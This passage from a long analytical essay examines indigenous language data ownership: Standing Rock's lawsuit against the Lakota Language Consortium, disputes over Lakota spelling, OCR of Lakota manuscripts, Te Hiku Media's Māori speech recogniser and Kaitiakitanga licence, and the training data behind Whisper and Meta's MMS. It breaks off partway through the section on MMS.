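On 10 October 2024 the council resolved to sue for all recordings of tribal citizens that the consortium had obtained, along with any derivative works, which could include the dictionary and the grammar. The suit was then filed as case COMP-25-287 in the tribe's own court. Six of its seven counts allege breaches of contract, and the seventh alleges violations of the tribe's Cultural Resource Code of 2015.

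The Lakota Language Consortium's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed on 15 May, asks the court to dismiss the case. Such a motion asks a judge to end a case before any evidence comes in, on the ground that the plaintiff would lose even if its version of the facts were right. Much of what is public about the tribe's complaint comes from passages that the consortium's lawyers quote to rebut them, so the tribe's case may be stronger than the motion makes it look. No ruling on the motion seems to have become public by early December.

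The lawyers' first argument is that the tribe sued too late. Tribal law bars any civil action brought more than six years after the cause arose, and they maintain that all the alleged breaches of contract are older than that. The tribe replies that time limits do not bind a government unless the statute clearly applies them to it, an old English rule that the US Supreme Court endorsed in 1878. The lawyers point out that the tribal code covers "any civil action" and makes no exception for the tribe. That does not help them much by itself, because the rule is meant for statutes with general wording. The court would have to reject the rule altogether, as courts in Colorado and New Jersey have done. The lawyers' fallback argument seems better. Several modern courts exempt governments from time limits only when they defend a public right, not when they enforce a contract as any private party might.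 The tribe could answer that it made these contracts to protect a language, which is a clearly public purpose.

The second argument is that the Cultural Resource Code took effect on 6 January 2015 and the council did not make it retroactive. This argument is strong for the early recordings, since nobody in 2007 could have obeyed a law passed in 2015. But it doesn't defeat the whole count, because the Code forbids selling, purchasing or receiving cultural resources on the reservation. A dictionary sold there in 2018 might therefore be a new violation even if it was based on recordings that were ten years old.

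Everything after 2015 therefore depends on what counts as a "cultural resource". Under the Code, cultural resources found on tribal lands are the tribe's property. Most of the definition concerns buildings, graves, pottery, bones and other things that a construction project might disturb, but it adds that the term "may include intangible resources that represent the Lakota/Dakota language", along with oral history and oral knowledge. The tribe reads this as covering recordings of elders. The lawyers answer that it would then also cover any traditional story a member writes down and sells, any film dubbed into Lakota for profit, and any painting that names a Lakota river, and that each would need the council's permission. They add that the tribe has never objected to members doing such things.

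They propose that the Code should cover only the intellectual property that the tribe already owns by other means, such as making it, buying it or receiving it as a gift. Jeffrey Nelson, one of the lawyers, says in mctlaw's *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit* that this would still be very protective of tribal resources. It is hard to see how, because the tribe does not need a heritage law to own a recording it has already bought, and the words about language and oral history would have almost no effect. A court might read the Code as limiting outsiders' trade in shared heritage but not members' work. But the passages of the Code in the motion do not make that distinction, so the judge would have to add it or the council would have to amend the Code.

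The lawyers also mention, in a footnote, that in October 2022, five months after the ban, the consortium sent the tribe all 12 recordings at issue, with a worldwide, irrevocable licence to use them free of charge. This gave the tribe what Ray Taken Alive had asked for two years earlier, at least for those 12 recordings. The licence does not transfer the copyright, and the lawyers don't mention the dictionary or the grammar in the footnote. According to Schafer, the consortium had gone further on its website, promising that the tribes would permanently store and own all the data.

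### What an elder's signature settles

In the Lakota story of Fallen Star, the hero's mother falls from the sky while digging turnips, but the details vary. In one telling, she digs a hole from inside the tipi when nobody is looking. In another, she misses her family and braids turnips into a rope, which breaks. If an elder records her version and signs the release, the consortium gains rights in that telling but not in the old plot or the Lakota words, so anyone else can still tell the story.

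This gives the consortium less legal power than its critics often suggest, but in practice it has more power than its legal rights alone would give it, because there are so few tellings. If one publisher controls a recording of an English fairy tale, a teacher can pick from hundreds of others. A Lakota teacher who wants Fallen Star from a fluent speaker of a particular band may find only one recording, and nobody can make another once the speaker has died.

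Both sides quote only the opening paragraph of the release, and that paragraph does not make the consortium's rights exclusive. The complaint, as the lawyers quote it, refers to "alleged exclusive rights" to publish what the elders shared. If the paragraph is the entire grant of rights, an elder could have given the same story to the tribal radio station the next day.

The phrase "all current or future formats" is the weakest part of the release as consent, since no speaker in 2007 could have foreseen every future format. Taken Alive adds that many elders were poor and may have needed the money. Both points cast doubt on whether the release meets the standard of free, prior and informed consent, even if it is valid as a contract. The lawyers say the speakers knew what they were licensing, but the motion includes no accounts from the speakers.

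United States copyright law lets an author cancel a licence she has signed, in a window that opens 35 to 40 years later, and if she has died her close family can do it for her. A signature therefore need not hand the data over for ever, as Taken Alive believes it does. If the courts treat the elders as authors of what they said on tape, families could start to reclaim the 2007 recordings in the 2040s, but they could not withdraw books that the consortium had already made from the recordings. That would also be very late for a language with 2,000 speakers, most of them old.

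A release also does not cover the speaker's family. When the consortium posted a recording of Delores Taken Alive on YouTube after her death, her grandson asked it to check with his father, who was administering her estate. It replied that Delores herself had given permission. That may be legally sufficient, but much of the bitterness came from this exchange and from the refusal to share the recordings, and both could have been addressed without deciding who owns a language. The consortium could easily have added a clause promising copies to the speaker's relatives, and called the family before publishing each recording after her death.

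### What tribal ownership would cost

The best argument for some tribal control is that each elder agrees only to sell a few hours of talk, while the buyer ends up with a dictionary, a grammar, a curriculum and an archive, and a great deal of influence over how the next generation learns. Taken Alive wrote that when the elders are gone, whoever controls the data will control the movement. A tribe could have bargained over that influence, but no single speaker could have, because the buyer did not yet have it when she signed.

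On its broadest reading, the Code would burden members who create work in Lakota. The website of the Lakota Language Reclamation Project, which publishes Taken Alive's essays, carries a Lakota script of the film *The Avengers*. Anyone selling a film dubbed from such a script on the reservation would need the council's permission. The current council would probably give it, but a later one might not. Tolman would have to seek permission for her own Lakota work from the council, which banished the organisation she chairs. Giving the council a veto over everything members write in Lakota seems worse than the problem the rule is meant to solve, and the tribe may not want that veto either.

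Tribal ownership of stories can also obscure the individuals who wrote them. Ella Deloria, a Dakota linguist who worked in the 1930s, was one of the best-known collectors of Lakota stories. The scholar Delphine Red Shirt has criticised her for using narratives by George Sword, a Lakota writer, without crediting him. Treating the stories as common property would not have given him that credit.

Then there is the question of which tribe. Lakota speakers live under several tribal governments, and two of the largest have taken opposite views of the consortium. If Standing Rock owned everything recorded on its land, an Oglala school at Pine Ridge that wanted to use a Standing Rock elder's story would have to ask another government for words in its own language. (The consortium has promised archives to both tribes, which avoids the problem for now.)

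*Speaking Authorship* proposes a change within copyright law. Congress would make a tribe the presumed joint author of any teaching or reference work on its language by a non-indigenous person. Under American law, co-authors can each use the work without the other's permission but must share profits from licensing it. Standing Rock could then have copied the grammar for its schools, and the consortium would have owed it part of any licensing profits. The rule would not affect members' own books. A publisher might avoid it by naming a Lakota author, and the tribe would become an author where the elder arguably has the better claim. Still, the rule would have met the main complaints with much smaller drawbacks than full tribal ownership.

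Taken Alive proposes a looser arrangement. He borrows the idea from Māori practice that a people should be guardians of its data, not owners. Lakota and Dakota people would get first refusal on jobs, grants and products that come from the language, and outside companies that profit would pay royalties to elders and communities. He does not insist on a council veto over members, but he says outsiders should get permission from the people, their elders and tribal authorities. He doesn't explain what should happen when these groups disagree, as the tribes do about the consortium.

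### "Standard" or "suggested" spelling

Linguists, missionaries and speakers have devised more than ten spelling systems for Lakota over more than a century. The language's name is written *Lakȟóta* in the consortium's system, *Lak̇ot̄a* in the system associated with the teacher Albert White Hat, and *Lakxota* in the system of Violet Catches, a first-language speaker and linguist. All three mark the same sound, a *k* released with a rasp like the *ch* in "loch". The consortium's version also marks the stressed vowel.

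The consortium calls its spelling system the Standard Lakota Orthography. It descends from one that linguists at the University of Colorado used in the 1970s, and the consortium traces it further back to Deloria. In a 2012 post, an administrator of the consortium's dictionary website argued that competing spellings had held back literacy, and that a language needs one system in which each letter matches one sound, so that learners can pronounce a word they have only read. The administrator also called older dictionaries inconsistent and claimed that most schools had adopted the new spelling.

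Taken Alive answered the post line by line in the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Lakota Orthography Reclamation*. He argues that the spelling does not meet its own standard because fluent speakers run sounds together, so that *wanyanka* becomes *wyanka* in ordinary talk. This is less convincing than some of his other points, since most spelling systems record careful speech, and English readers manage with "going to" although they say "gonna". He is more convincing when he says that many languages mark stress only in dictionaries, and that beginners have enough to learn without so many accents. He adds that people learn pronunciation by ear, which was true for thousands of years but is harder to rely on now that many learners rarely hear a fluent elder.

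Taken Alive mainly objects to who chose the standard spelling. White Hat worked out his spelling with elders and other teachers, and told teachers who wanted it as their reservation's official alphabet to take it to their own tribal government. The Rosebud Sioux Tribe adopted it. The consortium declared its own system the standard, and according to Taken Alive it listed as contributors people who had only chatted with its staff once. He also describes a commercial loop, in which the consortium's spelling leads learners to the dictionary and the dictionary requires the spelling. The consortium points out that it never copyrighted the orthography, so anyone may write in it. But Apple's Lakota settings for the iPhone also use it, and as with Mapudungun in Windows, other spellings can't easily match the advantage of coming with the device.

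Wright and colleagues report that the Standing Rock community adopted the consortium's spelling because its regularity makes it easier to teach, and reclaims it by calling it the "suggested" orthography, which keeps the initials SLO. But Taken Alive wrote in 2021 that schools on the southern side of the reservation had dropped the consortium's spelling and products. He would like more spellings, including one built from pictographs. The Dakota artist Marlena Myles is less patient with the argument. In her story *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, the trickster Uŋktómi teaches each reservation a different way to write, then laughs as the adults fight over spelling while fewer and fewer children speak the language. He laughs harder when outsiders start copyrighting the language and selling it back.

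### Teaching a machine to read the old manuscripts

Standing Rock has meanwhile been building its own archive. DELAMAN's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Language and Culture Institute* describes Wóoyake, an online hub for Dakota and Lakota material that institutions around the country have returned to the tribe, from writings of the 1870s to radio broadcasts and videos. Much of the written material exists only as scanned images, which nobody can search until someone types them out.

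Wright and colleagues, a team at the universities of California and Colorado that includes a Lakota speaker, set out in 2026 to speed up the typing of manuscripts. They chose this step after talking with people who work on Lakota revitalisation and education. Typing out manuscripts is mostly a bottleneck, while translating by hand is good practice for learners, so the team left translation alone even though automating it might have made a more impressive project.

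The team transcribed 44 pages by hand. Thirty came from Deloria's typescripts of the 1930s, with accents and other marks added in ink, and 14 from cleanly printed Colorado teaching materials. The researchers then tested several programs on these pages. The best of the small, freely available models had a character error rate of 17.1 per cent. It got under 3 per cent of the basic letters wrong but missed about 85 per cent of the marks above and below them, which can change one Lakota word into another.

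The fix was to train a second copy of the model to correct the first. The second copy takes the image of a line and the first copy's reading of it, and learns from the hand-typed pages to produce the right text. With about 35 training pages, the error rate on pages not used in training fell to 3.9 per cent, and nine training pages gave nearly the same result. A page in this collection has about 1,000 characters, so a proofreader would have about 40 errors to correct per page instead of about 175. The commercial program that the community's transcribers currently use had an error rate of 12.2 per cent after similar training.

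Those figures come from pages on which a person had marked out each line. When a program marked out the lines instead, it sometimes clipped off the marks above the letters, and the error rate rose to about 7 per cent, which is the more realistic number. The team did not measure how much time proofreaders would save, and left purely handwritten pages out of the test.

Despite the quarrel over spelling standards, an archive does not have to settle on one before a machine can read its texts. One model trained on both the Deloria and Colorado spellings did about as well as separate models for each, with an error rate of 5.4 per cent either way on Deloria's Lakota text. The model copies whatever spelling is on the page, which preserves each writer's choices. However, the test covered only two of more than ten spelling systems, and the Colorado system is closely related to the consortium's.

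The researchers published only a few short examples from the documents, so other researchers cannot rerun the tests on the same pages. The texts are in the public domain, but the team cites the CARE principles for indigenous data and tribal members' view that such material should not be open to everyone. The wider archive, including 1,137 pages the team scanned, is for use within the tribe. The team mainly tested models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so that transcribers do not have to upload the manuscripts to a company.

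## Māori speech recognition built by Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand. It has built a working speech recogniser and a written licence, both based on the Māori idea of guardianship that Ray Taken Alive borrowed. The speakers' own tribes run the station, so nobody had to persuade an outside company to consult them. But the staff still had to decide whose pronunciation the recogniser must get right and who else could use the recordings.

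The Māori language declined under pressures much like those on Mapudungun and Lakota. An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat pupils for speaking Māori. Later, as families moved to the cities, the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90 per cent to 12 per cent within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Campaigners won official status for the language in 1987, and the government began funding tribal radio in 1990.

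Te Hiku opened in December 1990. It belongs to five tribes of the Far North, Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu, and each appoints members of its board (Cleary, 2024, *Future-proofing te reo with data science*). The Mapuche had no comparable body. However, Te Hiku's board can't speak for the many Māori who belong to other tribes, some of whose voices are also in the data.

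### Why a radio station needed a recogniser

*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the station's own history, describes how the archive grew. Presenters interviewed native-speaking elders, and staff took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings. In 2012 Peter-Lucas Jones returned to his home town to run the station with his partner, Keoni Mahelona, a native Hawaiian with a background in engineering. The following year elders met at a local marae, a communal meeting place, and passed resolutions that started the station's move to digital technology.

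Radio alone could not reach most of the tribes' members, because 84 per cent of them live outside the Far North. Jones and Mahelona did not want to put the recordings on YouTube or Facebook, whose terms would have let the companies reuse them. So Te Hiku built its own website, which opened in 2014.

In 2016 Jones started a project to interview speakers in their nineties. He wanted learners to see a transcript beside each interview and to find the meaning of a word by hovering over it. Few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the interviews. A speech recogniser could have done much of the typing, but training one requires transcribed speech, which the station lacked.

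Transcribing recorded Māori takes an excellent ear, but someone with only moderate Māori can read a printed sentence aloud. Te Hiku Media therefore wrote sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and recorded people reading them, so that each recording was already paired with its text. In 2018 its Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori") project offered 5,000 dollars to the community group that sent in the most recordings. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed, and in ten days some 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases.

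Trust probably mattered more to contributors than the prize. Komene told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that Te Hiku had promised contributors it would look after their recordings and that they would still own them. The university team behind the Mapuzugun learning tool, by contrast, had struggled to find volunteers.

### From 400 hours to 5,000

Te Hiku trained its first recogniser on these recordings, starting from open-source software by the Mozilla Foundation. Read speech is not ideal training data for the archive, because people reading aloud usually speak more clearly than elders in conversation, and many of the readers were still learning Māori. The developers therefore also used native speech. ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* mentions 3,500 hours of it, with only some of the words and phrases labelled.

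*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) is the station's own technical account. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate on a test set that the staff prepared fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone, because the engineers also replaced the original design with a newer one, the Conformer, which is better at using context from elsewhere in a recording.

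Te Hiku's published accuracy figures are hard to compare. The Pulitzer Center gives 86 per cent for the first model, which would normally mean about 14 errors in every 100 words. Leoni and colleagues give a starting point of 27, about twice as many, so the two figures probably come from different tests. By late 2024 Cleary and the chipmaker Nvidia were both giving 92 per cent, which suggests a further small improvement on the 10 per cent error rate if Te Hiku measured both in the same way.

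The station has built several products on the recogniser. Kaituhi is a website that transcribes Māori audio, and Rongo is an app that gives learners feedback on their pronunciation. Papa Reo, the larger platform behind them, lets other developers process recordings with Te Hiku's models without receiving the models themselves. Jones and his colleagues were slower to release a synthetic voice because an early one did not meet their standard. The University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025) announced another pronunciation tool, which the university is developing with Te Hiku.

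### A better score and a worse transcript

Two or three language specialists at Te Hiku transcribe and check recordings before anyone uses them for training. For every new model, three or four data scientists and engineers look at the error rate, the specialists compare its transcripts with the correct ones, and then both groups meet. If the specialists don't think the model is ready, Te Hiku does not release it.

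One model failed this review after the engineers had fixed a different problem. In interviews, it tended to drop text when a second person began to talk and resume when the first speaker returned. To measure the problem, the specialists compiled an hour of test audio from a radio news programme whose items each run about four minutes and include a presenter and two interview clips. They corrected the transcripts and tested the recogniser on whole items and on pieces of under a minute, the length of its longest training clips. The engineers then joined recordings of different people end to end to give the model many more changes of speaker to learn from.

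The new model mostly stopped dropping second speakers, and its overall error rate improved. But the specialists noticed that it no longer reliably transcribed speech from the station's own region. Most Māori speakers pronounce *wh* roughly like an English *f*. Native speakers in the north commonly pronounce it as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling is the same everywhere. Earlier models had reliably written a spoken *hakarongo* as *whakarongo*, but the new one did so only some of the time. For example, it wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, a nonsensical pairing of "dance" and "front". *Whaka-* is one of the most common prefixes in Māori, so the error could affect many sentences.

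The overall error rate could fall even if northern speakers get worse transcripts. In an invented example, the test set has 10,000 words and the old model makes 1,200 errors, a rate of 12 per cent. The new model recovers 300 words that the old one dropped when the speaker changed, but it splits 50 northern words in two. Each split counts as two errors, one wrong word and one added word. The total is now 1,000 errors (1,200 − 300 + 100), so the rate falls to 10 per cent. Te Hiku has not published the real breakdown.

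The new model also began to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two short words that can open a sentence and show its tense. The specialists listened to the recordings, judged that either word would be grammatical, and decided that this fault could wait for a later version, but they would not accept the *wh* fault. Leoni and colleagues explain that the station answers to the five tribes, and that a lower error rate does not outweigh how the software represents them.

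One could argue for the opposite order, because a reader who sees *haka mua* knows at once that something is wrong, whereas a grammatical sentence with the wrong tense marker may pass unnoticed and misreport what an elder said. The specialists' ranking makes more sense if the aim is for speakers to have their speech recognised as correct. A recogniser that turns the ordinary speech of northern elders into nonsense fails them in the same way as the hypothetical coastal spell-checker failed the hill speakers.

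### The suspected cause and the repair

Many Māori speakers also use English, often in the same conversation, so the team wanted one recogniser for both languages and had added 930 hours of transcribed English speech to the training data. In English, the sound *h* is almost always written with the letter *h*, as in "happy". The team suspected that the English data had strengthened the recogniser's link between the sound and that letter, and so weakened the link that northern Māori needs, from the sound *h* to the letters *wh*.

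Removing the English would have tested this idea, but it would also have given up on bilingual speech. Instead the team added about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings, with pronunciations from around the country, and more than 500 hours of synthetic material that switches between Māori and English. After that the specialists were satisfied, the error rate fell again, and Te Hiku released the model. Nobody can tell which set helped more, because the team seems to have added both at about the same time, and the idea about the English remains a plausible guess.

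A careful engineer who spoke no Māori could have caught this fault by calculating a separate error rate for northern speakers, but earlier models had handled northern *wh* well, so there was no reason to run that test. Now that the specialists have found and described the problem, a program could check for it in every later version.

Their power over the release matters at least as much as their knowledge. Many companies hire native speakers to check output, but a company can still release a product after a checker reports a fault. Jones complains that Google and other global companies set a much lower standard for Māori pronunciation and involve no proficient speakers in making their tools, according to Scoop (2024), a New Zealand news site.

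Giving two or three people a veto also has risks. A northern station might be slower to notice that the system handles Tūhoe speech badly than to notice a problem with northern *wh*. The Tūhoe people live further south, and many of them pronounce *ng* as *n*. Te Hiku tries to limit this risk by balancing some datasets by tribe, age and gender, and by including both native and second-language speakers. The published account comes entirely from the station's staff and doesn't give error rates by region, so outsiders can't check how well the balancing works.

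### The terms of the licence

Te Hiku calls its licence a Kaitiakitanga licence, from *kaitiaki*, a guardian or caretaker, and has written separate versions for its data and its main tools. The developer version, the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, opens by explaining why the tools are not simply public. Te Hiku argues that most Māori and other indigenous people lack the resources to profit from public goods, so opening everything up would mostly help others and allow a digital form of colonisation.

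Developers also need Te Hiku's permission, which it may grant if it decides that their intentions fit Māori customs and values. An ordinary open licence lets anyone who meets a few written conditions use the material without asking. Deciding case by case lets the station treat a school and an advertising firm differently even if they want the same tool, but developers can't know beforehand whether they will get access.

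Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, meaning that it holds them on behalf of other people and has duties to those people. Guardianship differs from ownership in how the station behaves, but the difference has little effect in court. Te Hiku can refuse access because it controls the servers and holds rights in the software, much as any owner would. Its licence depends on the kind of property law that guardianship is meant to replace.

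According to Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, the licence forbids surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty, and users must sign a binding agreement to this effect (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*). Without the ban on building collections, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori broadcasts through Te Hiku's recogniser and train a rival on the transcripts. The ban also prevents a Māori scholar from using the recogniser to build a text collection for research, unless Te Hiku makes an exception.

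Whoever sends data for processing remains its guardian and may choose whether Te Hiku can use it to improve the service. So if another tribe transcribes its own elders through Papa Reo, the licence gives Te Hiku no claim to the recordings. Under Rongo's terms, however, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of what learners share with it.

The original licence also says that any benefit from the data must go back to its source. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* explains that Te Hiku reinvests it in its mission of passing on the language. This arrangement is much closer to what Taken Alive wanted from the Lakota Language Consortium than anything in the release his grandmother's generation signed. However, Te Hiku has not set a fixed share or royalty rate, and it does not promise money to individual speakers.

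Te Hiku describes the licence as a work in progress and may revise it. That is sensible for a new kind of document, but a small company that has built a school app on Papa Reo would have reason to worry. Elisa Loncon complained that the Mapuche could not correct the Mapudungun version of Windows themselves, and her complaint also applies here to some extent. A Māori developer who dislikes something in Te Hiku's recogniser can't repair it without the station's agreement. The important difference is that the station's board, unlike Microsoft's, answers to Māori tribes.

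Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori critic of open data who writes on Māori data ethics, dislikes the wording of Te Hiku's licence. He argues that discussions of data sovereignty have ignored traditional Māori models of property in favour of European ideas about Māori society. He has proposed five licences, based on Te Hiku's, that refer to documents including the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

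### The Sámi developers' objection

A team that builds tools for the Sámi languages at UiT The Arctic University of Norway shares most of Te Hiku's concerns about outsiders who copy scarce texts. In *The Ethical Question*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024) call the licence a good strategy, but they object that it rules out much legitimate open-source use, because users of an open-source product can't all write to a few people for permission every time. They also doubt that big companies will care about another licence when they have already copied this material from the internet in disregard of copyright.

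The first objection is strong for any tool that many people build on. If a volunteer added Māori dictation to a free word processor, everyone who later copied, changed or passed on the program would also need the station's agreement. The usual definition of open source also excludes bans on particular uses, so projects such as Debian, a widely used collection of free software, could not include Te Hiku's tools in their main distribution even with the station's agreement.

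Te Hiku does not seem to have answered the Sámi team directly, but its own writings address the same issues. In his 2022 conference slides, Mahelona argues that privileged groups may gain more from open goods than others do, and compares putting indigenous speech into Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of donated recordings, with taking artefacts for museums. Jones, Mahelona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kaitiaki* that the usual case for open data leaves out indigenous voices and the harm that open data can do them. On this view, losing the volunteer with the word processor matters, but less than a company selling the language back to the people who supplied it. Jones and Mahelona had seen firms try to do this. After the first Kōrero Māori app came out, an American translation company asked Māori speakers for recordings, which the station's team regarded as data theft.

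The museum comparison is unfair to Common Voice, whose contributors volunteer their recordings. Te Hiku has also gained a great deal from openness. Its first recogniser began as Mozilla's free software, and Mahelona urges other stations, in slides, to embrace open software and hardware. The station's position is more consistent than it may look, because it distinguishes code, which small and large groups can use equally well, from recordings, which are worth most to whoever has the most computers. A trained model is harder to classify because it falls somewhere between the two, but Te Hiku treats it like the recordings.

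Te Hiku Media largely concedes that having to ask permission is a burden. Its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says that a small team can't answer every request and will put indigenous communities, and those working to support them, first. It also points readers to a guide for writing their own version of the licence. This would spread the work of giving permission across many communities, but a programmer who wanted to support ten languages might then have to negotiate ten sets of terms.

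The second objection, about companies that ignore licences, is harder to judge. Te Hiku relies less on the licence than the criticism suggests, because it keeps its training recordings on its own machines, where companies can't copy them, and lets outsiders use only the service. Interviews that anyone can play online are more exposed, and so are Māori recordings elsewhere, which is why Te Hiku has criticised OpenAI's Whisper as a case of colonisation. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. As of 2022, no other organisation had used the licence, and there were doubts about whether a court would enforce it.

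The licence may be most useful with companies that care about their reputation. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that a tool on a website is not the same as one on everybody's phone. To reach phones, Te Hiku will probably have to work with large companies, and Jones says the licence sets the ground rules for that. Written conditions should help the station negotiate with those companies even if nobody ever sues over them.

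### Who pays, and whether others could do the same

The New Zealand government has paid for most of this work. Ka Hao, a state fund for the Māori language, supported Kōrero Māori in 2018. The following year the government awarded Te Hiku and Dragonfly Data Science, a local company, 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years for Papa Reo, according to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019). Papa Reo was the only project not based at a university to win money in that round. Its funding began in 2020 and should run out in 2027. In 2023 Te Hiku won another state research grant, for a platform that would bring together Māori and English sources on climate resilience.

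Te Hiku bought some of its processors at half price through a programme from Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, and the station set them up in Kaitāia. Nvidia describes the project on its company blog and has an interest in publicising it, because Te Hiku built the recogniser with Nvidia's software.

The public usually expects to be able to use the results of publicly funded work, but New Zealand taxpayers can't download Te Hiku's data. The best defence of this arrangement is that the same state spent generations driving the language out of schools, and that it awarded the Papa Reo grant to a Māori organisation whose work is meant to stay under Māori control. The money also went into local skills. Nine of the 11 people on the data science project were indigenous when Leoni and colleagues wrote. But depending on government money leaves the station exposed to changes in policy. In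 May 2026 the New Zealand Government set aside 48 million dollars over four years for Māori broadcasting (*Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori*, 2026), but that money is for the whole sector and does not replace the Papa Reo grant.

Few other peoples have these advantages. Māori make up about 17 per cent of New Zealand's population, and ITU News puts the number who speak the language well or very well at over 50,000. At the Kōrero Māori campaign's average of seven and a half minutes per person, 500 willing readers would record about 62 hours of speech. The remaining speakers of Makah, on the Pacific coast of the United States, number around a dozen and would record about an hour and a half. Michael and Caroline Running Wolf, who are trying to build a recogniser for Makah, were encouraged by Te Hiku's success, but Makah is also harder for existing methods because it expresses whole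 sentences as single words. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network on indigenous AI, thinks most communities are too small to repeat what Te Hiku did.

Languages related to Māori have better prospects. A Cook Islands researcher started from the Māori data and reached about 70 per cent accuracy with only tens of hours of recordings. That is too low for unattended transcription but may be enough to give a transcriber a first draft. Papa Reo aims to do the same for Hawaiian and Samoan. In *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025), Jones imagines a network of small computing centres that indigenous peoples would own and run on renewable energy. Nobody seems to have estimated what this would cost yet.

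Building a synthetic voice takes much less data than building a speech recogniser, because the voice needs to speak in only one way, while a recogniser has to cope with different accents, age groups and noisy rooms. IEEE Spectrum's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026) describes how a team at the University of Waikato made a Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings. The researchers adapted a free set of Māori pronunciation rules so that the model did not have to learn them from scratch. They compared three open-source systems and chose Piper, which had the best results and can run offline on a local machine. A small community could probably use the same method to make a voice that reads lessons aloud, but it would still have to transcribe recordings of its elders by hand.

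## Speech models trained on indigenous languages without asking

Te Hiku Media recorded Māori speakers who had volunteered, and it does not let outsiders download the results. Two American companies, OpenAI and Meta, let anyone download their speech models, and neither seems to have asked the communities concerned. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, which was trained on audio from the web and recognises speech in about a hundred languages, including Māori. In May 2023 Meta released Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), a set of models that recognise and produce speech in 1,107 languages. Most of the speech used to train MMS came from readings of the New Testament.

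### The hours labelled Māori

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts it had found on the internet, but does not name the websites. In *Source of audio used to train Whisper*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Mahelona asked where the 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian had come from, and whether OpenAI had taken them from YouTube. The reply was that only OpenAI knew. The training data were still secret in 2024, when Gaido, Papi and colleagues surveyed such models in *MOSEL* and found none that was fully open source. Outsiders therefore can't check what terms the original uploaders had set.

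Much of the 1,381 hours that news coverage has treated as Māori speech, including Chandran (2023) in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, may be English. OpenAI used a program to guess the language of each recording. Recordings whose guessed language matched their transcript went into the training data for transcription, while those with an English transcript and a different guessed language went into the data for translation into English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* does not list any transcription hours for Māori, so the 1,381 hours must be recordings that the program labelled Māori and that came with English text.

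The same rule gave Whisper about 9,000 hours of "Welsh" for translation. The researchers found that most of this was English speech with English captions, which the program had misclassified as Welsh. They do not discuss Māori, but Whisper's translation scores suggest a similar problem. The best Whisper model of 2022 scored 10.2 for Māori on a 100-point scale of overlap with a human translation. It scored 27.7 for Macedonian, for which OpenAI had only about 30 hours of translation data. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because Macedonian benefits a lot from its close relatives Bulgarian and Serbian.

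If the hint is right, OpenAI took far less Māori speech than its critics believe, and it released a Māori system without a clear idea of how much Māori it was trained on.

### How well Whisper transcribes Māori

OpenAI tested Whisper on FLEURS, a set of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences in 102 languages. The largest model in the first release had a word error rate of 45.7 per cent for Māori. A version that OpenAI trained for longer had an error rate of 38.5 per cent for Māori and 4.2 per cent for English. The smallest model, which suits cheap devices, had an error rate of 94.5 per cent for Māori, which makes it useless for that language.

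These figures are less reliable than they look. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024), a team at Te Hiku Media, checked the Māori part of FLEURS for errors. They found only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. The translator had used *taumaha*, which describes a physical or emotional weight, for heavy traffic. One speaker said *haehae* ("slash") where the text had *hiahia* ("want"), so a recogniser that correctly transcribed the recording would be marked wrong on that word.

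Te Hiku built its own test from 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. As the station's recogniser improved on those four, it got worse on FLEURS. Te Hiku accepted this because it wants learners to hear and read the speech of native elders. It keeps the test private to protect the speakers' data, so OpenAI cannot use it to improve Whisper.

Te Hiku also tried fine-tuning Whisper, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more relevant set of data. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the station's account, the station used recordings it holds under its Kaitiakitanga licence. The fine-tuned model made far fewer errors, added punctuation and followed the speakers' exact words more closely, but the station refused to deploy it on ethical grounds. It continued with its own recogniser, which has 120 million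 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1,550 million in the largest Whisper.

### Meta and the recorded New Testament

Meta's data are much easier to trace. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,626 recordings of the New Testament in 1,362 languages, about 55,000 hours in total, collected from Faith Comes By Hearing, a Bible charity in New Mexico, and two other Bible websites. The team could match the audio to a written text well enough to train a speech recogniser for 1,107 languages, which left about 40 hours per language.

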